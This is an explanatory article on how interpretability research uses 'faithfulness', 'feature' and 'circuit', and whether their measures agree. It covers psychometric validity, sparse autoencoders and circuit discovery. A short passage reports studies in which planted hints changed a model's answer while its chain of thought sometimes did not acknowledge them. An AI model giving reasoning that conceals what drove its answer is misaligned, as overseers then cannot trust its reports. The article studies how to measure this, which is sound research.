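# Faithfulness, circuit and feature in interpretability research: what the words mean and whether their measures agree

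## What are the jingle and jangle fallacies, and how could they arise in interpretability?

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In this field, a feature is roughly a unit of what the network represents, and a circuit is a part of its computation that is thought to produce some behavior. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Papers differ in their precise definitions of these terms and in how they measure them.

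Psychologists have had this trouble for a century with words like "intelligence" and "anxiety", and they have named two mistakes it can lead to. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they capture different things because their names differ. Recognizing either mistake requires some terms from the theory of psychological testing.

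### Constructs, and the measures that stand in for them

Psychologists can't observe anxiety directly, so they infer it from evidence such as sweating palms, questionnaire answers and a roommate's opinion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls anxiety a construct, meaning an attribute of people that researchers postulate and assume to show up in test performance. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) applies the term beyond people, to gravity and to the capabilities of AI systems, since an evaluator sees only performance on particular tasks. Faithfulness is also a construct, because researchers infer it from how a model behaves under various manipulations.

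An operationalization is the concrete procedure or formula that stands in for the construct. In an animal experiment, hunger might be operationalized as "hours since the last feeding". Cronbach and Meehl used this example to show how an operationalization can differ from its construct. A theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept elapsed time as equivalent to hunger, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has spent.

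Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. The two psychologists explained it with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) We can use that correlation to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does require interpretation, because X might measure academic ambition instead, and ambitious students would sweat over a failed exam too. The example therefore adds more results. X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and at .68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates at all with social class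 or vocational aim, which counts against the ambition reading. The case for X as a measure of anxiety proneness rests on all of these results together, including the near-zero correlations.

This work would be unnecessary if a researcher could check X against the true answer. Cronbach and Meehl reserved construct validation for situations where no available criterion is fully adequate, and interpretability is mostly in that situation. Outside small models that researchers build with a known mechanism inside, nobody has a list of the real reasons for a model's output against which to grade an explanation. A measure may still become trustworthy without such a list, as the thermometer did. People first judged temperature by touch, and they began to trust the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved far more regular than touch (melting points of the same material barely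 vary on it), and a physical theory later explained why, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

Reliability is the consistency of a measure's results across repetitions, items or raters. A formula computed on fixed inputs can return the same number every time and still measure the wrong thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one continuum. They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. If two faithfulness scores both come from deleting words in the input and measuring how the output changes, their agreement is closer to reliability, so it supports their validity less than it appears to.

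The two kinds of evidence most important to this subject come from the same paper. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity is low agreement between measures of constructs that are supposed to differ. People tend to overlook discriminant validity, although a test can fail by correlating too highly with a measure of something else. The classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of "mental alertness", a measure of general ability. Campbell and Fiske rearranged part of Thorndike's data. Three subtests of social intelligence, covering memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Their correlations with the subtests of mental alertness ran from .29 to .48. The social subtests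 had at least as much in common with general mental ability as with one another, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

However, Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests of one construct correlate less than expected, the fault may lie in either test or in how the researcher has formulated the construct.

### Who named the fallacies, and how people mix them up

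The word "jingle" comes from a Professor Aikins and "jangle" from the American psychologist Truman Kelley, although secondary accounts often credit Kelley with both. In a chapter on measuring pupils' achievement, Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927) takes an example from a 1904 book by Edward Thorndike, the father of R. L. Thorndike. The phrase "college student" covers part-time and full-time students, residents and extension students, freshmen and graduates, but because it sounds the same each time, people come to treat it as a single concept. Kelley reported that Thorndike quoted Aikins as calling this the "jingle" fallacy. Kelley introduced "jangle" for the opposite error.

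Kelley's example of jangle was the pair "achievement" and "intelligence". Schools gave pupils tests under both labels and treated the scores as two separate facts about the child, but he estimated that at least 90 percent of what the two kinds of test measured was the same. The gap between the scores was mostly noise, yet schools sorted whole classes by it when they divided each child's achievement age by the child's mental age. Kelley called this "a sheer absurdity", though he did not deny that a small difference existed, or that a very good test might occasionally find a child who was high on one and low on the other.

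Researchers sometimes confuse the two terms. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 papers that measure social concepts such as bias or ideology from embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a text. They warn that two papers may both report "bias" while measuring different mixtures of things, so results seem to accumulate under one label although the variables are not comparable. They cite Kelley and call this a textbook setting for the jangle fallacy, but by Kelley's definition it is jingle, because one name covers different things. The mistake is understandable, because they also describe a real setting for jangle, in which researchers reuse nearly identical similarity scores under the names of quite distinct constructs.

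Both patterns appear in AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently, as one would expect if the shared name covered different things. Benchmarks labeled "reasoning" and "knowledge" ranked models about as similarly across the two labels as within either one, as if both names covered much the same thing. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, matched the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it matched the other bias benchmarks. This is plausible given questions like the one in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model must say who is strong. The right choice is that the passage does not settle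 it, and a model may miss that through prejudice or simply through poor reasoning.

These correlations alone are not enough to show that anyone has committed a fallacy. Desai and colleagues note that a safety concept may have several real dimensions, in which case weak correlations reflect the concept rather than bad measurement, and that one general ability may raise scores on all the capability benchmarks. Some new names are also justified. Benchmarks of "over-refusal", which test whether a model turns down harmless requests, rank models almost in reverse of the refusal benchmarks, so the new name marks something that "refusal" did not cover.

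### Parts of a language model, and how researchers remove them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It does this using its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, to compute other numbers, called activations, for each input. When researchers say a model "represents" something about a sentence, they mean they find it in the activations.

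Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token, the model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its results to it, so the stream is a running total that later layers can use. Attention heads and neurons both add to the stream. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a layer usually has a dozen or more of them. Neurons are units in the other half of the layer, which processes each token separately, and each neuron has one number per token, called its activation. At the top of the stack, the model converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

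Researchers usually test whether a component matters for some behavior by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with something else and seeing how the model's output changes. The replacement is commonly zeros (zero ablation), the component's average activation over some set of texts (mean ablation), or its activation on a different input (resampling ablation).

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give different results for the same component. Suppose a neuron's activation usually lies between 3 and 5, averages 4, and is 5 on the sentence being studied. Zero ablation changes it by 5, to a value that may never have occurred in training. If the output collapses, that may be because later layers depend on the usual activation of about 4, and the neuron may have carried nothing specific to this sentence. Mean ablation changes it by 1 and removes only what was specific to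 the sentence, although the average can itself be unnatural (a neuron that is always at either 3 or 5 is never at 4). Resampling replaces it with the neuron's activation on another sentence, which changes it by 0 to 2 and always gives a value that occurs naturally. But this brings in information about the other sentence, and the result depends on which sentence the researcher picked.

The standard test case for such experiments is indirect object identification, or the IOI task. The model receives an unfinished sentence like this one:

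> When Anna and Tom reached the station, Tom handed the ticket to

The sensible next word is "Anna", the name that has appeared only once. To predict it, the model must somehow register that "Tom" occurs twice and favor the other name. The task is popular because it is simple enough to study in detail, has a clear right answer, and allows small controlled changes. Replacing the second "Tom" with "Lucy" keeps the sentence grammatical but removes the repetition, and therefore the reason to prefer "Anna". Replacing it with "Anna" instead makes "Tom" the right answer. Either altered sentence can supply the activations for a resampling ablation. The first removes evidence, while the second adds evidence for the wrong name, so the second will often look more damaging even though both experiments are called resampling ablation.

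Researchers usually score the IOI task by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

logit difference = logit(Anna) − logit(Tom)

Anything that raises the logits of both names equally, such as a component that detects that some name should come next, cancels out of the difference. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a logit difference of 3 makes "Anna" about 20 times as probable as "Tom" (e³ ≈ 20), and a difference of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable. Suppose that ablating one attention head reduces the difference from 3 to 1. By this measure, the model has lost two thirds of its preference for "Anna". A cruder measure, how often the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, doesn't change on this sentence because "Anna" still ranks above "Tom". Both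 results are correct, so a report of "the effect of the head" is incomplete unless it states the measure and the kind of ablation.

### One word, several measurements

Scores that papers publish under a single word depend on choices of this kind. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that point to the parts of an input responsible for an output, and showed that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The problem also affects chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a planted hint had changed a model's answer, and counted the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. A search for telltale phrases classified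 74.4 percent of the cases as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases the search missed raised the figure to 82.6 percent, while a separate language model judging the same texts alone gave 69.7 percent. Young attributes the gap to what each method counts as acknowledgment, since the phrase search counts any mention of the hint, whereas the lone judge had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

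The jangle fallacy can also arise with terms related to faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues observe that parts of the literature use "fidelity" and "completeness" as synonyms for faithfulness. A reader who treats a fidelity score and a faithfulness score as two separate facts about an explanation may be repeating the schools' error with achievement and intelligence. "Completeness" can also lead to the jingle fallacy, because in work on circuits it refers to whether the circuit contains everything in the model that contributes to the behavior. Borrowing from psychology adds more words with more than one meaning. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies ideas from the psychology of judgment to language models, includes a table of "false friends", terms that the two fields share but use differently.

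Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a common requirement that leaves some choices open, and that different uses of an explanation can justify different choices. On that view, several measures may all be legitimate. The fallacy is to assume that they measure the same thing because they share a name, for instance by comparing faithfulness rates from two papers and concluding that the model with the higher rate is the more honest reasoner.

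Two papers that report "faithfulness" may not have measured the same thing. Their use of the same word isn't evidence either way, nor is how carefully each paper computed its score, which bears mainly on reliability. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, researchers would have to apply both measures to the same explanations of the same models and check whether the scores agree. The two measures would also have to agree with each other more closely than either does with a measure of something else, such as how convincing people find the explanation.

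## What do researchers mean by a "feature"?

Researchers disagree about what kind of thing the word "feature" names, whereas those who disagree about faithfulness at least agree that they are scoring explanations. Suppose a language model reads a sentence about Paris. The claim that the model has a "Paris feature" could be about the sentence, one neuron, a pattern across many neurons, or a second network trained afterwards.

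### Six meanings

In ordinary machine learning, a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text mentions Paris". The text has that property whether or not a model detects it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) narrows the meaning to interpretable properties that the model computes. Calling something a feature in this sense requires evidence about the model as well as the text.

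Even this sense is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a model has learned but people have not yet discovered, such as a chemical structure that the protein-folding system AlphaFold might rely on. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

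Other researchers use the word for something inside the model. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four things they use it for: neurons, directions, the units of sparse autoencoders, and the nodes of circuits.

Researchers who call a neuron a feature assume that the network's own units are the ones to interpret. They have some reason to, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from all other axes in the same space (researchers call this a privileged basis). But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron might fire for both Paris and semicolons, which would make it a poor candidate for a Paris feature.

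A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation. If the activation is a list of 768 numbers, one can picture it as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and "more Paris" as movement along some line through that space. A neuron is the special case in which the pattern involves a single number. Researchers often look for directions with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a property from the activations. Someone who says that features are directions accepts that the activation is a sum:

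activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is present.

On this view, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions, and when the features were rare enough, the networks arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbors in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a fully present feature also looks like about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of each neighbor. The network can tolerate or filter out that error if few features are present at once. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the errors can be much smaller. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, because features that outnumber the neurons have to share them.

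Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something larger. They treat whether the subspace means anything as a separate empirical question, so their definition assumes very little. Researchers claim much more when they use the word for a node in a circuit, because a node has to affect the result. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a node in a causal graph, with an input side (what determines its value) and an output side (how its value affects the result). A probe that detects Paris perfectly gives evidence only about the input side.

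The remaining sense, the unit of a sparse autoencoder, is the dominant one at present.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One autoencoder that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had a dictionary of 49,152 directions, about 42 of which were active on a typical token.

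The encoder comes first. It takes the activation x and computes one number for each dictionary entry:

f = σ(Ex + b)

Each row of the matrix E is a pattern to look for, b shifts the thresholds, and σ turns negative results into zeros. The list f is called the sparse code because nearly all its entries are zero. Each entry is called a latent, and a latent is active when it is above zero.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

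x̂ = Df + c

Each latent has its own column in the matrix D, called its decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant c.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce a loss with two main parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on activity, for example the sum of all the numbers in f, and λ sets its weight. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in f for each token.

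Researchers came to call latents features because the method, like the superposition hypothesis, treats an activation as a sum of a few directions out of very many. When they then looked at the texts that activated a given latent, they often found a common theme, such as legal citations or adverbs of frequency. Some conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features, but the loss doesn't measure meaning or how the model later uses a direction. Joshi and colleagues point out that training yields a set of sparse directions with low reconstruction error, but doesn't establish that this set is unique. In their glossary, Leask and colleagues define a latent as a learned feature of the autoencoder "rather than a feature of the data".

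### Do two autoencoders find the same units?

If latents were the model's own features, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should learn mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights.

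Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They ran it separately on the encoder patterns and the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space of this size are almost always close to perpendicular.

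By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42 percent of their latents. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the others. Unshared latents can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

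Overlap between autoencoders fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Older designs with a penalty on total activity overlapped more than TopK designs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one design, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is hardly any evidence that two autoencoders have found the same units.

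Latents can have low overlap across seeds without being noise. Ghosh and colleagues summarize work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall into small subspaces that do recur across seeds. If that is right, the subspace may be a feature of the model, while the directions of the individual latents within it depend on the seed.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they inserted latents from a dictionary of 1,536 one at a time into a dictionary of 768. A latent that duplicates something already in the small dictionary usually makes the reconstruction worse, because it adds the same information twice. If the reconstruction improves, the small dictionary was missing something. The 657 latents with a similarity below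 0.7 to everything in the small dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction.

Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. It represented each direction as a sum of about four units from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein was split into units for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the units accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete.

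The sparsity penalty encourages compound latents. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, and an input contains both at strength 1. Two latents, one for each property, reconstruct it at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" latent, with a direction of length 1 halfway between the two directions, reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. With three colors and three shapes, the compounds take nine latents and the simple properties take six, so only a larger dictionary has room for the compounds.

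Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, think that atomic features may still exist. They proved that if a model's activations are sparse sums of atoms, autoencoders with a suitable level of sparsity should recover the most common atoms first, and larger autoencoders should add rarer ones. They tested this on two text-embedding models, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the latents at size 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different kinds of data shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents, while pairs of results from principal component analysis, an older method, mostly shared no components. Narrower latents replaced some broad ones in mid-sized dictionaries, but the broad ones reappeared in the largest dictionaries.

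These results conflict less with the seed experiments than they seem to, because a common core of latents can persist while many rarer ones change from run to run. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents tended to be the unshared ones, although some unshared latents fired often. But a latent that persists is not necessarily atomic. If "blue square" is common in the data, every large dictionary may contain it for that reason, even though it is a compound.

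### Planes and neurons

A standard autoencoder gives each latent a single direction, so it can't represent a two-dimensional feature as one unit. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible.

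To find candidates, they grouped latents that pointed in similar directions and looked at the space each group covered. In GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger model, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's position along one axis always narrows down its position along the other.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly. The researchers moved the activation from one day's place on the circle to another's and set everything outside the plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation. Here the plane is a better candidate for the feature than the individual latents in the group, which each cover only a piece of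 it. GPT-2 also had the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, so a clear representation does not show that a model can use it for the task. It's also unclear how common such features are, since the search found few other interpretable ones.

Single neurons have turned out to be better units than many researchers thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would let Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They measured faithfulness by how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained after mean ablation of everything outside the set. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, roughly the same number as with autoencoder latents.

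Earlier comparisons had favored latents partly because of what they counted as neurons. A neuron's activation passes through another set of weights before the layer adds its result to the residual stream. The earlier work used the outputs of those weights, where the axes have no special status. This was another small jingle problem, because "neuron" was being used for two different things. Switching to the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each unit's importance closed the remaining gap. The result does not show that each of the 200 neurons has a single meaning, because a polysemantic neuron can still be useful for verbs.

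### Do the quality scores agree?

Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. The traditional ones are sparsity and reconstruction. To compute loss recovered, a common reconstruction score, researchers replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how well the model still predicts text, on a scale where 0 is the result of zero ablation and 1 is the original model's result. For automatic interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, and the score is how well that description predicts which other texts activate the latent.

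In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight scores to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The scores ranked the designs differently. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow latents at once, scored best on five of the eight in the usual range of sparsity, but its reconstruction was worse than that of the TopK designs at the same sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automatic interpretability, but for most designs they made it harder to isolate a concept in a few latents. The researchers chose not to combine the scores into one number because any weighting would be arbitrary.

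Results are similar for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adjusting latents. *SAEBench* did not include a general steering score. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 autoencoders from one layer as a defense against prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Neither sparsity nor reconstruction error consistently predicted which autoencoder gave the best balance of safety and usefulness.

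*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows that part of this disagreement is a fault of the scores, and doesn't just reflect the different ways an autoencoder can be good. When Chanin compared four deliberately different autoencoders, the rankings from different scores had an average correlation of +0.44. With four variants of one design, the kind of comparison researchers usually need, the average was +0.08. Even two versions of one score could disagree. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a given concept, and on the similar autoencoders its rankings with one latent and with ten correlated at −0.4.

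Some of this is because the measures are unreliable. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The best version of sparse probing varied by 0.2 percent of its average. One version of targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the latents for one category leaves other categories alone, varied by 23 percent. Some scores also fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

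To test validity, Chanin used artificial activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had built from 16,384 known directions in *SynthSAEBench*. With these, it is possible to calculate how closely an autoencoder's decoder directions match the real ones. Sparse probing tracked this match fairly well, with correlations of up to +0.87 across 35 autoencoders, while targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin had constructed from the true directions, below 11 of the trained ones. The artificial data are sparse sums of directions by design, so these tests can show that a score detects features if features are directions, but they can't show that features are directions in a real model.

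Chanin couldn't check automatic interpretability this way because it requires real text, but there are other reasons to doubt it. He reports that in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that baselines with random features matched trained autoencoders on automatic interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automatic interpretability scores to choices in the scoring procedure.

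Several replacements appeared in 2026. The version of sparse probing that did best in Chanin's audit uses 113 datasets instead of the original's 5. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a framework based on "atomic interpretable units" to detect latents that mix meanings or duplicate each other. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with human-labeled concepts, then checks the matches on pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. A measure of quality should at least distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and this paper's scores were the only ones in its comparison that did so reliably.

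### One city, three methods

Suppose a researcher looks for the Paris feature in a language model in three ways. She trains a probe to separate mentions of Paris from mentions of other cities, which gives her a direction. She searches the neurons and finds one that fires strongly on Paris. She searches an autoencoder's dictionary and finds a latent that does the same. All three do very well on her test sentences.

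This agreement is weak evidence that they are one feature, because ordinary sentences about Paris contain the word "Paris", a capital city and a French setting all at once. She needs texts that pull these apart. The results might look like this (the example is invented):

| Text is about | Neuron | Latent | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, by name | active | active | active |
| Paris Hilton | active | silent | silent |
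| "the French capital" | silent | active | active |
| Lyon | silent | silent | active |

Here the neuron detects a word, the latent detects a city and the probe detects something about France. Calling all of them "the Paris feature" would be the jingle fallacy. Small mismatches are harder to judge because autoencoder latents sometimes miss inputs they should detect. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on an arbitrary few of them because other latents activate on those words instead. Researchers call this feature absorption.

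Suppose instead that the three agree on every text. The researcher would next compare their directions, and it's easy to compare the wrong ones. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature in the activation from the probe vector that reads it out. For example, if a model represents Paris as (1, 0) and Lyon as (0.8, 0.6), a probe that responds to Paris and ignores Lyon has to point along (1, −1.33), since 0.8 − 1.33 × 0.6 is about zero. The cosine similarity between that probe and the Paris direction is only 0.6, although both are correct directions for the same feature. The researcher should therefore compare the probe with the latent's encoder pattern and the neuron's input weights, and compare the latent's decoder direction with the neuron's output weights.

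She also has to compare what the neuron, the latent and the probe direction do. RAVEL, one of the tests in *SAEBench*, moves latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. She needs to know whether changing each of the three by a comparable amount changes the same answers. If one changes only the country and another also changes the language and the landmarks, they are different features.

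Even if the neuron and the latent have matching effects, they could produce the same answer by separate routes. If the neuron lies just before the point where the autoencoder reads the residual stream, she can raise the neuron's activation while holding the latent's contribution fixed. If the neuron then has no effect, its influence ran through the latent. An unchanged effect would mean that the model has at least two things that deserve to be called a feature.

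Interventions can also create a connection that the model doesn't normally use. Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gets one extra neuron, which registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. If a method can use any direction, it can end up with one halfway between this neuron and the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Swapping values along that halfway direction makes the verb's number depend on the subject's gender. They found such spurious features in real models too, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. So the researcher should check that the part of her direction that detects Paris also affects the answer on its own.

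Engels and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the weekday circle. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they located the circle once with a probe and once with the plane they had found by grouping autoencoder latents. Moving the activation to a different day shifted the logit difference to −2.58 with the probe and −2.01 with the plane, where a lower number means a stronger push toward the new day. The two methods gave similar results in layer 8, but when they were applied to layer 6 without retraining, the probe had almost no effect (0.03) while the plane still gave −2.32. The probe had apparently picked up something specific to layer 8.

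The latent for Paris might also match no single neuron. Arora and colleagues found that small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps in a task that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. A latent could correspond to such a set. Each neuron would then be part of the feature, and searching for a one-to-one match would be a mistake.

### Is a loose word good enough for now?

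Elhage and colleagues left the definition open because they thought it was important to "not prematurely attach to a definition", and later work gives them some support. If the field had defined features as neurons early on, superposition would have been hard to state, and defining them strictly as lines would have excluded the weekday circle. Geneticists also used the word "gene" for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of. This worked because different breeding experiments gave the same order of genes on the chromosome, whereas experiments on latents do not yet agree in this way.

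Using "feature" loosely does little harm while researchers are guessing at what a model contains. It does more harm when they count features or apply a result about one kind of unit to another. Joshi and colleagues complain that papers use "feature" for different quantities, which makes their results hard to compare. "Only 30 percent of features are shared" is true of the latents in one experiment, but it does not show that 70 percent of what Llama represents is an artifact. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could one day list every feature in a model and so verify that it will never lie. What that list contains would matter a great deal, because a list of latents from one autoencoder would omit many that a different random seed would have found.

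## What do researchers mean by a "circuit", and would two analysts find the same one?

Researchers call the part of a model's computation that leads from one feature to another a circuit, for example the part that leads from detecting that "Tom" occurs twice to answering "Anna". Even a complete list of the model's features would not explain how this happens. Researchers usually draw a circuit as a graph, in which nodes compute something and edges carry the results to other nodes. Papers differ in what the nodes and edges are, how much behavior one circuit has to cover, and what test a component must pass to be included.

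### Seven uses of the word

The current use of "circuit" comes from work on vision models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier in which neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies feed a neuron that detects cars. The weights favor windows at the top of the image and wheels at the bottom. A circuit in this sense is a group of features plus the weights that join them. Researchers find it by reading the weights, so they don't have to choose a task first.

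Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the word "circuit" to transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They rewrote each attention head as two products of weight matrices and called each product a circuit. One determines which tokens the head attends to, and the other determines what it copies from them. They also described heads that work as a pair. The earlier head labels every token with the token before it. If the text so far is "A B … A", the later head attends to B, because B is labeled "A", and copies it as the prediction.

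In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues treated a circuit as the part of a model that performs a particular task. They looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for the IOI task. In their account, some heads detect the repeated name, others keep later heads from attending to it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their program, ACDC, tests individual edges, so it can keep one head's influence on a second head while discarding its influence on a third.

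Later work changed the nodes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used autoencoder latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. For *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a "replacement model" with sparse units much like latents in place of the neurons. Each of their attribution graphs covers one prompt and describes the replacement model directly. The researchers then intervene on the original model to check whether it works the same way. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training, forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves far fewer connections to examine.

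| Work | Nodes | Edges | Scope | Admission test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | features of a vision model | weights | whole model | the weights form a pattern people can interpret |
| Elhage and colleagues (2021) | attention heads | products of weight matrices | whole model | algebra on the weights |
| Wang and colleagues | attention heads | paths between heads | one task | swapping activations changes the answer |
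| Conmy and colleagues | heads and MLP blocks (the halves of layers that hold the neurons) | one component's output to another's input | one task | removing the edge changes the output by more than a cutoff |
| Marks and colleagues | autoencoder latents | one latent's estimated effect on another | one task | the estimated effect exceeds a cutoff |
| Anthropic | units of a replacement model | direct effects between units | one prompt | contribution to the output on that prompt |
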